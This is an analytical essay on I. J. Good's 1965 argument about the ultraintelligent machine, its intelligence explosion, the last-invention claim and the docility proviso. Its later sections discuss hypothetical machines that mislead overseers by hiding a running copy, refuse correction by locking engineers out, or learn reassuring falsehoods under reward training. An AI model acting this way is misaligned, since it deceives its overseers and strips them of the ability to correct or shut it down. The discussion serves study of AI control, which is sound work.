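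Physical limits pose a similar problem. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that pushing more energy through a circuit eventually overheats it. Chalmers agrees that physics will stop the growth somewhere, but he sees little reason to think that humans are close to the limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it recently.

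Thorstad's remaining general objection is that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear growth in performance. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

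This is a real difficulty for anyone who expects faster hardware alone to produce the explosion, but the evidence from games depends heavily on which scale is used. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one and a lead of 800 about a hundred to one. If a player's rating rises steadily, the player's odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure of intelligence, and Chalmers's appeal to intuition does not settle the question.

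Thorstad's most convincing objection is to Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average human. The comparison is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will stay high through many generations. It also relies on treating intelligence and the ability to design things as the same. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Restating the example purely in terms of design ability does not help, because the computers Turing designed could not design anything, and it is odd to call his lead over the average person in design ability "small". Without the example, Chalmers has only his expectation that a 10% increase would lead to breakthroughs, which Thorstad describes as a restatement of the proportionality thesis.

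But much of what Thorstad attacks goes beyond Good's conclusion. Good said that the explosion would leave human intelligence "far behind", without saying by how many orders of magnitude. His first machine already leaves people far behind by definition. If the gains halve and the machines stop at 120, people are even further behind than they were when the first machine stood at 100. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to intelligence far above human levels. Good's first machine is at or near that level before it has designed anything. A critic who accepts that somebody will build such a machine has therefore conceded most of what is alarming in Good's paragraph, whether or not the machine has successors. Thorstad concedes less, granting only that machines may come close to human intelligence.

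### AI research by AI in late 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, but they are not yet better than people at all of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, speed up the company's own work. OpenAI estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development" (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Jaffe and Sherburn, in *TasteVal* (2026),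 tested judgment separately from coding. On eight AI research problems, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem. This is the clearest case so far of a machine surpassing people at part of designing AI, though the researchers chose the problems and supplied a quick, reliable score for every attempt. When they withheld the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, but with so few problems the drop could be chance.

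The study also has some bearing on whether each gain makes another possible. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every fourteen months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has doubled about every fifteen months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, and found no component that was new to the literature. They found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the problems may not have required new ideas.

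Jaffe and Sherburn then put their result into an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep algorithms improving on its own. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself when the return to researcher quality is above about 0.21. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this return at between 0.15 and 0.3, so progress may or may not sustain itself, though most of the range is above the threshold. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of the spending.

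## Why it would be the last invention, and at what cost and date

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people "need ever make". He was claiming that people would no longer have to invent things, though they still might. An engineer who enjoys designing clocks, for example, could go on designing them after a machine had designed better ones.

### What people might still have to invent

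Without an intelligence explosion, the definition of an ultraintelligent machine is not enough to support the last-invention claim. A machine that far surpasses everyone at all intellectual work is a far better inventor than anyone, but one machine has limited time. Suppose it can devise a new medicine in a day or a better kettle in an hour, while people take ten years over the medicine and a month over the kettle. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to design 24 kettles, it could devise a medicine. People who want both should therefore leave the medicines to the machine and design the kettles themselves.

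More machines, or faster ones, would remove the limit on how much a single machine could invent, and an intelligence explosion would presumably supply them. Good gave the explosion as his reason both times he claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but he did not discuss this limit.

The claim also assumes that the machine invents things people need and can get hold of, since otherwise people would still need to invent things themselves. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat paraphrases Good as meaning that machines would meet all of man's needs. That is closer to Good's 1959 lecture, in which he expected that nobody would have to work, than to the 1965 paragraph, which mentions only inventing.

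Good's definition covers only ability, so a machine that can invent but refuses to would still meet it. Good considered one such case, from a science fiction story in which a machine would not design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He thought this problem could be overcome, even if machines can be egotistical, because the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

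This reply may save the argument for an intelligence explosion, since a machine that keeps improving itself does not need a successor. It gives much less support to the claim that the machine would be the last invention. A machine could keep improving itself for its own purposes without ever developing a medicine for people, who would then have to keep looking for medicines themselves. They would need at least one more invention, a machine willing to help them. Good's condition that the machine be docile presumably rules out most refusals to help, although strictly it requires only that the machine tell us how to control it.

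Good's proviso that the machine be docile does not help other people if the machine obeys its owner and the owner keeps the results. If a company's machine invented a cheap source of energy, for example, the company could use it in its own factories and sell it to nobody. The company would never need to invent anything again, but everyone else would be in much the same position as before, or a worse one if they had to compete with the company. Good wrote of what "man" need do, treating humanity as a single group, and did not address who would receive the inventions.

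Good expected the machines to create social problems, and he thought they might be able to solve them too. But even if a machine worked out a fair way to share its inventions, its owner would still have to agree to it. Good's claim that the machine would be the last invention people need to make therefore depends on an assumption about owners or governments as well as one about the machine.

### The claim with and without its proviso

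Good stated the claim a second time at the start of his conclusions, writing that an ultraintelligent machine will more probably than not be built within the twentieth century "and that it will be the last invention that man need make". His reason was that the machine will lead to an intelligence explosion, which will transform society in an unimaginable way.

| | Early paragraph | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|
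| Date | None | Within the twentieth century |
| Odds | None | Better than even |
| The explosion | Follows because the machine "could" design better ones | The machine "will" lead to it |
| Docility proviso | Included | Left out |

In the early paragraph, Good argues about what an ultraintelligent machine would make possible if someone had one. His conclusion is a forecast, which is much easier to get wrong.

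It is not quite clear what the better-than-even odds apply to. If they apply to the whole sentence, Good was committed to considerable optimism about docility. Suppose he gave the machine a 60% chance of existing by 2000. For the whole sentence to have a better than 50% chance of being true, the machine, if built, would need a more than five-in-six chance of being the last invention people need. By his own earlier account, it could be that only if it were docile.

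He probably did not mean this. In the section that contains the proviso, he also wrote that the sign of the machine's value is uncertain, meaning that it might do enormous harm. Given that view, he is unlikely to have settled on five in six without comment. The simplest explanation is that he was summarising and assumed the proviso without repeating it. Both statements are in the same paper, so there is no reason to think he changed his mind between them.

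Because Good's conclusion omits the proviso, writers can quote it in full without mentioning that proviso. To leave it out when quoting the early paragraph, as Barrat says writers almost always do, they have to cut Good's sentence short.

### Bowden's objection and the figure of double

B. V. Bowden had worked for the manufacturer Ferranti in Manchester and edited *Faster than Thought*, a symposium in which 24 experts explained digital computing machines. Yet he saw no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a human, since human brains are easier to make. A speaker at the engineers' meetings of January 1963 said something similar. Good took these remarks to show that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

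The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of discussion notes, distinguishes a machine that does a task as well as a human "at any price" from one that does it at the price of a human, and points out that the two would affect society very differently. Bowden's objection about price applies to the expensive kind, since nobody would pay billions for one more ordinary mind. But if the price fell below a human wage, many employers would want such a machine, which also would not need twenty years to grow up.

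Good could have answered this way, but he relied instead on his guess that double the cost would buy an ultraintelligent machine, which would be worth having at almost any price.

Good's own numbers do not support the figure of double the cost. If the extra money were spent on artificial neurons, the machine would have twice as many neurons as a person. But whales have more than that, by the estimate he cited, and show no evidence of engineering ability.

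The money might do more if spent on speed or other equipment. Good wanted to give the machine a large conventional computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval system, which he said "would add little to the total cost". A mind of ordinary ability that thought very fast, did exact arithmetic and had an enormous library would outdo people at a great many things for much less than double the price. But it might still have only ordinary ideas, as might an average mind running a million times faster.

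Human brains provide some further support, since a great mathematician's brain is not noticeably more expensive to grow or feed than anybody else's. Large differences in ability therefore need not require much more material, which makes it plausible that a little more money, spent well, could take a machine from ordinary to outstanding. The comparison does not show that a little more could then take it far beyond anyone who has ever lived, because no human brain has reached that level.

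There is also general evidence on the other side. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a complex device usually gains little from a spectacular improvement in one part, and further equal improvements to that part bring smaller and smaller gains. For example, the power of a personal computer at a given cost doubled every couple of years, but people using word processors noticed only a small difference. The example is a little unfair to Good, since a word processor mostly waits for a person to type. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that twice the money buys a different class of machine.

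Chalmers's idea of an extendible method, which a better designer can improve, is a more careful version of Good's reply. It gives a reason to expect that whoever reaches human level by such a method can go beyond it, but it provides no estimate of the extra cost. Good's "double" is best read as a guess that this cost would be modest.

### A megakeynes

The guess matters very little because Good thought the machine would be worth so much. He started from an estimate by a writer named Carter that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, Good wrote, "although the sign is uncertain". Since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he suggested a value of one megakeynes, or a million times the value of Keynes.

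Good supposed that artificial neurons would cost ten dollars each, and that all the neurons of a brain "and of a whole man" might then be simulated for a hundred billion dollars. That sum would buy ten billion neurons, the number Good (1959) had given for the brain alone. He had given about ten times as many for the whole nervous system, so by his earlier figures the money would pay for the brain but not for the rest of the man.

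He did not think anybody would provide such a sum. He considered more than a millikeynes, a thousandth of a keynes, unlikely, and thought even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!" The table converts his amounts at the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound.

| Amount | In Keyneses | In pounds | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most that funders were likely to provide | 0.001 | 100 million | 280 million |
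| Simulating ten billion neurons | 0.36 | 36 billion | 100 billion |
| The value of Keynes | 1 | 100 billion | 280 billion |
| The value of an ultraintelligent machine | 1,000,000 | 100,000 trillion | 280,000 trillion |

On these figures, the machine is worth nearly three million times what the neurons cost. Even if Good was wrong about "double" by a factor of a thousand, the project would still have been an excellent bargain. But the likely budget was less than a third of one per cent of the neurons' cost, so the builders would have needed neurons at about three cents each or a way to manage with far fewer. A gambler who stakes one millikeynes to win one megakeynes breaks even with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning.

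Such a calculation would justify almost any research project with a tiny chance of success, which is a good reason to distrust it. The prize is also enormous only because Good included the indefinite survival of humanity. A megakeynes is more than the world of 1965 could have produced in many thousands of years, so no improvement in medicines or engines could be worth that much.

The uncertain sign of the machine's value is a more serious problem. Suppose the machine is worth plus one megakeynes if it turns out well and minus one if it turns out badly. With a 60% chance of turning out well, its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2 megakeynes. At 50% the expected value is zero, and at 40% it is minus 0.2 megakeynes, so even the cheapest possible machine would be a terrible purchase. A change of ten percentage points in those odds shifts the expected value by hundreds of thousands of times the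 hundred-billion-dollar price. Good's own valuation therefore makes the machine's price almost irrelevant compared with its behaviour, although he wrote more about the price.

It is also doubtful that the machine would be worth more than Keynes "by definition". The definition guarantees only that it can have better ideas. Keynes was valuable to the world because he published his ideas and governments acted on some of them. A machine that refused to work, or worked only for its owner, might be worth much less to everyone else.

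### The forecast for the twentieth century

Good did not explain how he arrived at the twentieth century, but the date fits well with his other estimates. He expected that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants. That would have left twenty years to build the machine, the same time he had allowed in 1959 to develop a really useful artificial brain.

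The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, and there was still none in late 2026. Armstrong, who studied AI predictions at Oxford, notes that many other experts must also have been wrong, because their predictions have ranged from AI being impossible to its being imminent.

Good's forecast of better than even odds allowed for failure, but the failure still counts against it. If he meant 60%, he gave a 40% chance that the machine would not arrive by 2000. A sceptic who gave it a 10% chance of arriving would have put 90% on that outcome, so the result favours the sceptic by a little more than two to one. As a Bayesian, Good would have had to accept that as evidence, though it is not very strong.

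Unlike the predicted date, the argument in the early paragraph is conditional. It concerns what would follow if somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, and nobody has. The missed date shows that the forecast of when it would arrive was wrong, but it neither refutes nor supports the intelligence explosion or the last-invention claim. Even a proof that people could never build the machine would only make the argument pointless, without showing that any step in it was mistaken.

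The failure has some indirect bearing on the later steps. Good evidently underestimated how hard it is to build a machine that matches people at everything. He relied on the same sort of judgment in believing that going well beyond them would only double the cost, so he may well have been too optimistic about that too.

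## How Good thought the first machine would be built

Most of Good's 1965 paper is about how to build an ultraintelligent machine. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", meaning a very large network of simple units modelled on nerve cells. Nobody knew how to wire such a network so that it would think, so he looked for a theory of how the brain stores and retrieves words, which engineers might then copy.

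### Hebb's cell assemblies

Good started from a theory by the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. A nerve cell fires for about a thousandth of a second, but a thought can outlast the sight or sound that caused it. *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó* (Brown, 2026), a history that draws on Hebb's unpublished notes, traces his explanation to the closed loops of neurons described by the anatomist Lorente de Nó. Activity can keep circulating in such a loop after the stimulus ends.

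In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), Hebb added a rule for learning. If one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. Neurons that are often active together therefore become a group, which Hebb called a cell assembly, and activity in part of the group can set off the rest.

In Good's version, an assembly is a large number of neurons that can all fire at least once within about half a second. It usually corresponds to a single conscious thought, such as a word or a familiar phrase. An active assembly inhibits the rest of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) enough to keep any other assembly from being very active. A ten-second sentence is therefore a sequence of about twenty assemblies.

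Good guessed that one assembly occupies about a thirtieth of the cortex. He got this figure from a type of library card on which each index term is a set of holes punched at random places. The cards can distinguish the most documents if about half the places have holes. With 20 terms to a card, a number he took from the game of twenty questions, each term should use a fraction *f* of the places such that (1 − *f*)²⁰ = ½, which makes *f* about 3.4%. He admitted that this was not much better than a guess. With five billion neurons, this fraction gives each word about 170 million, so each neuron must belong to a great many words.

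The obvious alternative is to give each word its own neuron. For a vocabulary of 30,000 words, connecting every word to every other in both directions would take nearly 900 million fibres. Good thought that only a small part of such a machine could be working at any moment.

### What subassemblies add

If only one assembly is active at a time, something else has to keep track of what came before it. Good's example is a person who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Suppose this person has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. In 3.14159265, a 4 follows the first 1 and a 5 follows the second, so the assembly for 1 cannot determine the next digit on its own.

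Good therefore proposed subassemblies, smaller groups of neurons that are more densely connected than the assembly they belong to. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. Some last only a second and others several minutes, so each digit leaves a trace that fades in steps. After 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, the traces show which digits the person recited and how long ago, and together they activate the assembly for 5. If no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, traces of the last six digits are enough to recite all 500. Someone could test this by having the person recite more slowly. The slowest pace at which the recitation still worked would indicate how long subassemblies last.

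Good also used subassemblies to explain unconscious thought, the illogical course of dreams, and flashes of inspiration. He had no measurements to support these explanations, and his idea needs testing all the more because it fits so many things so easily.

Good made two other changes to Hebb's theory. Hebb had not originally assumed any inhibition, and his student Peter Milner pointed out that without it a single assembly would eventually fill the whole cortex. Good added a central control, an idea he took from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, which inhibits the inactive parts of the cortex more strongly as overall activity rises. He also made learning a matter of chance. Each time a connection helps to fire a neuron, it has a small probability of becoming one step stronger, and if it goes unused, it has a small probability of becoming one step weaker. This prevents all the connections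 from reaching full strength, and it explains why people gradually lose memories they never recall.

### Recall as a library search

Good thought that remembering something is like finding a document in a library, with clues in place of index terms. Suppose a reader gives the terms W₁ to Wₘ. If each term supplies independent information about a document D, then

log P(D | W₁ … Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + … + I(D : Wₘ)

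Here P(D) is the probability that D is the document the reader wants, before the reader gives any terms. The term W multiplies that probability by some factor, and I(D : W) is the logarithm of that factor. If D starts with a chance of 1 in 10,000 and two terms each multiply it by 50, the chance rises to 25%.

Terms are seldom independent, though. Someone who has already said "ferry" adds little by saying "boat", so the formula would count much of the same evidence twice. The full formula has corrections for every pair of terms, every three terms and so on, far more than anyone could estimate by counting. Good suggested that the brain makes these corrections through the subassemblies that its assemblies share.

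The following example shows how, using Good's words "ferry", "bus" and "fare"; the rest is invented. Real subassemblies would be groups of neurons without such clear labels.

| Word | Its subassemblies |
|---|---|
| ferry | boat, water, passengers, journey |
| ticket | paper, money, passengers |
| fare | money, passengers, journey |
| bus | road, wheels, passengers, journey |
| fish | water, scales, food |

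When somebody hears "ferry", its assembly fires and breaks up, and suppose that all four of its subassemblies stay active. Two of them also belong to "fare", two to "bus" and one to "fish", so all three words are now easier to think of. Then the person hears "ticket". In Good's formula, the pull of two recent words B and C on another word A is

|A·B| + |A·C| − |A·B·C|

where |A·B| is the total strength of the subassemblies that A and B have in common. If every subassembly has a strength of 1, the pull on "fare" is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. For "bus" it is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and for "fish" it is 1. "Fare" is therefore the likeliest to come to mind, leaving aside the influence of the central control. The subtraction is there because "passengers" belongs to all three words and should count only once. The brain doesn't have to calculate anything, since the result is just the number of A's subassemblies that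 are active.

The listener can make this connection without ever having heard "ferry" and "fare" together. A machine that relied on counting how often words occur together would miss it. Also, 30,000 words form about 450 million pairs, too many to learn by counting. But the example assumes that "ferry" and "bus" already share the right subassemblies. Good supposed that words occurring in similar contexts gradually produce an assembly for what they have in common, such as "vehicle". He considered making sure of this one of the most vital problems of the design, and he did not solve it.

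Good calculated a limit on the overlaps. If unrelated assemblies each occupy a random thirtieth of the cortex, two share about 5.6 million neurons, but six share only about seven neurons, and seven assemblies share less than one. The brain could therefore make corrections for about six words at a time. Good did not think this mattered much, because statisticians can usually ignore such high-order effects.

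### Meaning as an economy

A long telegraph line distorts pulses, so equipment along the line replaces each blurred pulse with a clean one, a process engineers call regeneration. Good thought that listeners do the same when they replace a sound with a word and forget exactly how it sounded. They then replace the words with their meaning, which is why people often remember what a passage meant but seldom its exact wording.

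Storing meanings instead of wordings takes less space. Good supposed that any proposition can be stated in a hundred ways, so a brain that stores it once needs a hundredth of the storage required for every wording. The saving is greater for associations, because two propositions have 100 × 100, or 10,000, pairs of wordings, and one link between the meanings can replace the links between all those pairs. A hundred was a pure guess, but whatever the true number is, the saving on links is its square. Good expected the first machine to be extremely expensive, so he concluded that it would have to work with meanings.

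A listener who identified each sound before considering the whole word would make too many mistakes, unless the speaker had what Good called "priggish accuracy". The listener does better to keep several possibilities open, each with a probability, and use the context to choose among them. The lingering subassemblies could do this because they can be more or less active.

Good also proposed a way to measure what a statement S means to a particular listener. For each thought A that might come next, one takes

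log [P(A | told that S is true) / P(A | told that S is false)]

given the listener's preceding thoughts and frame of mind. Suppose that a traveller has a 20% chance of thinking of the bus next if told that the ferry is cancelled, and a 2% chance if told that it is running. The ratio is 10, and its logarithm to base 10 is 1. The meaning of the statement is the whole collection of such numbers, for every possible next thought in every situation. Good compared the two answers with each other, and not with the traveller's state before hearing either, because what a statement means should not depend much on whether the listener already believed it.

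Nobody could write all these numbers into a machine, but Good thought that a network with the right design and settings would learn meanings from reward and punishment, as a child does. He wanted to give it artificial limbs and senses of sight and touch so that a person could teach it more easily. He considered a baby's first grasp of objects and sounds more remarkable than anything it learns later, so he expected most of the difficulty to be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

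### Why "ultraparallel"

Good used "ultraparallel" to mean that millions of units could operate at the same time. Computers might seem not to need such parallelism if they gained the million-fold speed advantage he expected.

Good's figures suggest that a computer imitating the cortex's five billion neurons one at a time would be too slow. Even at a million times the speed of a neuron, it would take 5,000 times as long as the cortex. If only a thirtieth of the neurons needed attention at any moment, it would still be more than 150 times too slow, without counting the thousands of connections on each neuron.

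Good took recall as further evidence, because neurons are too slow to search a large memory one item at a time. He also cited the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of word frequencies, which requires the effort of finding the *r*th most common word to grow roughly as log *r*. Finding the thousandth most common word would then take about three times as much effort as finding the tenth, whereas searching through a list in order of frequency would take a hundred times as much.

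Good was not certain that the machine had to be ultraparallel. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may need many of its operations only to guard against failures, and a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer. But he thought it very wasteful to leave most of a machine's components idle.

Wiring millions of units together would be difficult, so Good suggested giving many of them tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two units tuned to nearly the same frequency would be connected, and learning would improve the tuning. He also thought money could make up for a lack of ingenuity. A well-designed machine with a billion components might learn to be ultraintelligent, and so might a much more carelessly designed one with ten trillion. At his price of ten dollars per artificial neuron, the careless design would cost $100 trillion instead of $10 billion.

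In a December 1993 interview with the statistician David Banks, published as *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), Good recalled that the perceptron and Hebb's book had provoked him to write the paper. He also said he had thought neural networks "as likely as programming" to lead to an intelligent machine. This is more cautious than the paper, where he called neural circuitry the most likely choice for the first ultraintelligent machine. But the machine in the paper also includes a conventional computer, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. Good told Banks that brains use both methods, since they have a parallel structure and also use language and reasoning.

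### The theory since 1965

Hebb's part of the theory has held up fairly well. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity* cites experiments that detected assemblies in the auditory and visual cortex. Good's idea that memories are associated through shared parts also has a modern counterpart. *Formation and retrieval of cell assemblies*, a simulation of part of a mouse's hippocampus, starts from the proposal that neurons belonging to more than one assembly may encode such associations. Its assemblies overlapped by 5%, close to the 3.3% that Good's assemblies would share if each were a random thirtieth of the neurons, though this may be a coincidence. Neither paper tests Good's main addition, the idea that subassemblies outlast their assemblies and fade in steps.

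Good was right about the general kind of machine, at least so far. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, and they run on chips that do many calculations at once. They do not use subassembly theory or radio links, or start with the education of a child. Developers train them on datasets and then refine them for particular tasks, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Computing with assemblies continues as a separate line of research, which *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) presents as an alternative to today's networks. In *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain*, Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou (2025) built a simulated network on Hebb's learning rule and a few other principles of neuroscience. It learned from a modest number of sentences what words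 meant, which were nouns and verbs, and how to order them in new sentences. This suggests that Hebb's rule can support language, but only at a very basic level.

### Does the explosion argument need the theory?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on subassembly theory. It applies equally to any machine that meets his definition, whatever principle it is built on. In his conclusions, Good allowed that the first machine might not use a neural network, and hoped that the theory would still contribute to psychology in that case. The explosion also depends on the later machines, and he declined to guess how those would work.

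The theory supports only the first premise, that somebody will build an ultraintelligent machine, and supports it rather weakly. Good still wanted mathematical proof that one cortex could hold enough distinct assemblies. Failing that, he suggested experiments on an artificial network of about 50 × 10,000 × 10,000 neurons, as many as the cortex has, though he expected people to try smaller networks first. If the theory is wrong, his forecast for the twentieth century is less credible, but the later steps of his argument are unaffected.

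Even a perfect copy of the brain would only match a person, which falls short of Good's definition. Good suggested that the machine could improve on the brain by using more of the corrections in the retrieval formula, keeping a complete film of its experiences, and holding a train of thought somewhat longer than twenty assemblies. These changes would give it a far better memory than anyone's, but would less clearly make it a better inventor. He also thought that longer trains of thought would stop helping at some point, because the ideas would become too complex for a network of that size to relate to one another.

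## The condition that the machine be docile

Good described the first machine's memory and education at length, but gave its obedience only half a sentence, the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain how to make a machine docile. His plan to teach it like a child, by reward and punishment, was the closest he came to a method.

### What the words require

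By "docile" Good probably meant giving no trouble, the usual modern sense, because he was writing about control. The word once meant teachable, which would suit a machine that learns like a child. At least one reader has objected to it, in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, as the language of men who thought it dangerous to educate women, or of colonists who kept the people they ruled in ignorance. This complaint would be serious if the machine could feel, a question Good left open. But it doesn't affect the last-invention claim, which depends on whether people get a docile machine, not on whether they ought to want one. Good also expected people to fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them. Fear is an odd response to a docile machine, so he evidently did not take docility for granted.

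Good required that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." This is a fairly modest condition, since the machine only has to be docile about that one question, though it must also be able to explain the answer. Good expected the machine to end up teaching its instructor, and its lessons would presumably include how to control it.

Barrat takes Good to mean that people will not know how to control the machine, so it will have to tell them. That is the natural reading, but the word "keep" complicates it a little, because people can only keep a machine under control if they already control it. Good seems to have assumed that the machine would be manageable at first, and that the difficulty would be keeping it that way.

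A docile machine might also truthfully answer that there is no way to control it. By Good's definition, it would be far better than people at looking for a method, but the definition does not guarantee that one exists.

Good's condition requires the first machine to be docile but does not mention the later machines it designs. If people control the first machine, they can order it to build only machines that they can also control, but it may not know how. Its successor will be cleverer than it is, so it faces much the same problem that people faced with it. Nothing in the intelligence explosion makes the machines more docile as they become more able. A designer can measure whether a new machine is better at designing and correct early flaws, but it is much harder to measure whether the machine would still be honest if it had nothing to fear from people.

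Suppose each machine has a 99% chance of producing a successor that is docile enough, and that people lose control for good after a single failure. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, and the chance that every machine is docile enough is about 61%. With a 90% chance at each step, the overall chance falls to about 0.6%. These figures are invented, and docile machines might get better at making docile successors. Still, the last-invention claim holds only if docility lasts through the intelligence explosion, which is more than Good's condition requires.

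The condition applies only to the last-invention claim. Good did not make the intelligence explosion depend on docility, and he was right, because a disobedient machine can design a better machine as well as an obedient one can. If the machine is not docile, the explosion may still happen, and people will need at least one more invention, a way to control or survive it. The title of Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention*, can also be read to mean that nobody will be left to invent anything.

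### Obedience, truthfulness and shared aims

"Docile" could mean that the machine obeys orders, that it answers questions about itself truthfully, or that it has the same goals as people. A machine could meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

A machine could obey every order and still mislead its owners. If they asked how to shut it down, it could point to a switch that works without mentioning the copy of itself running in another building, because nobody asked about copies. Ordering it to tell the truth wouldn't prevent this, since its answer was true. If they ordered it to mention everything relevant, it would have to decide what they would consider relevant. Obedience gives the owners control only over what they think to ask about, and they wanted the machine's advice because they didn't know what to ask.

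A machine that never deceives anybody but refuses to let anyone correct it would satisfy Good's condition to the letter. It would explain which of its connections determine its aims, how an engineer could change them, and why no engineer will be able to get into the room to do so. People would then know how to control the machine but be unable to do it. Its truthfulness would still have some value, because people who asked early enough would learn that they should cut the power while they still could.

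Either of these machines could have the aim of serving human beings, which Good had wanted to give machines in 1959. The misleading machine may hide its copy because it believes people would be worse off without it, much as a doctor might keep bad news from a patient. The truthful one may lock the door because it expects the engineers to do the job badly. Either machine might be right, but people could not overrule it if it were wrong about what is good for them.

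lukeprog's timeline includes a fictional example, Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947). Its machines have the directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise people who resist. Their directive mentions both service and obedience, so the makers had apparently thought of docility.

The table shows how the two imaginary machines fare under each meaning of the word.

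| Machine | Docile if that means obedient? | Docile if that means truthful? | Docile if that means sharing human aims? | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys but misleads | Yes | No | Possibly | Control over what they think to ask about |
| Truthful but refuses correction | No | Yes | Possibly | A warning |

For Good's purpose, the machine must tell people truthfully and fully how to keep it under control, and must not prevent them from acting on what it tells them. This requires less than obeying every order, and much less than sharing every human aim.

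AI companies now try to train their models in some of these habits. The field usually calls this work "alignment", which means getting an AI to do what its makers or users intend. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that trains models to understand what users are actually asking for and to act on it within safety limits. The models should also verify what they did and report their limitations honestly. These aims cover truthfulness and obedience to the spirit of an order. If the training worked, it would rule out the trick with the hidden copy.

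### Why trust the advice?

An ultraintelligent machine could work out how people might control it, if there is a way, but they would have to trust the machine before they had its method. Whether it would tell them the truth depends on its aims, not its ability, and those aims result from what its builders did before it existed to advise them. To get advice they could rely on, the builders would already have to have solved much of the problem by getting the aims right; otherwise the advice may be false.

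A machine clever enough to be dangerous would no doubt know what people meant. That knowledge would not make it any more inclined to do what they wanted, just as knowing exactly what his victims want doesn't make a successful swindler any more inclined to give it to them.

The builders might try to avoid this problem with an instruction such as "once you understand what we want, want it too", but they would have to build it into a machine that did not yet understand it. They would need to define understanding people and wanting the same things in terms the simple machine could use. If the definition contained a mistake, the machine would pursue the mistaken version as it became cleverer. It would eventually realise that its builders had meant something else, but it would have no reason to change its goal.

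Good's plan to teach the machine by reward raises another difficulty, because the instructor can only reward answers that seem right. In chess, a lost game soon exposes a bad answer. But if the question is how to control a machine cleverer than the instructor, a reassuring falsehood may earn the same reward as the truth, and the machine may learn to give reassuring answers whether or not they are true. A machine that seeks rewards also has a reason to behave well while the instructor can withhold them, so its good behaviour during that time is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

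Suppose people think there is a 60% chance that the machine is honest. They ask the machine how to control it, and it gives a clear, convincing answer. An honest machine would very probably give such an answer, but so would a dishonest one, because lying well is an intellectual activity and an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses everyone at such activities. The answer is about equally likely in either case, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is about 1, and its logarithm, which Good called the weight of evidence in his statistical work, is about zero. People should therefore still think that the chance of honesty is about 60%.

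### Starting with a little docility

Good's argument can survive this objection because he required only a machine that was docile enough, not a perfectly safe one, and a person can often get useful advice from an expert without entirely trusting them. People could begin with a machine only slightly better than they are, or better only at research, and ask it to help make the next one more honest. Each machine would need to be only docile enough to help with one step. This approach fits the long transition that Good hoped for in 1959 better than it fits his 1965 paragraph, in which the machine giving the advice already far surpasses everyone.

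Advice may also be easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2,021 takes some work, but confirming that 43 × 47 is correct takes very little, no matter who supplied the numbers or why. If advice about control were this easy to check, people could safely take it even from a dishonest source.

Even an imperfect check could help a great deal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the machine is honest, an honest machine always gives true advice, and a dishonest one always gives false advice. Suppose also that a check passes all true advice but only a tenth of false advice. If the machine's advice passes, the chance that the machine is honest rises to about 94%. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality would raise it to more than 99%.

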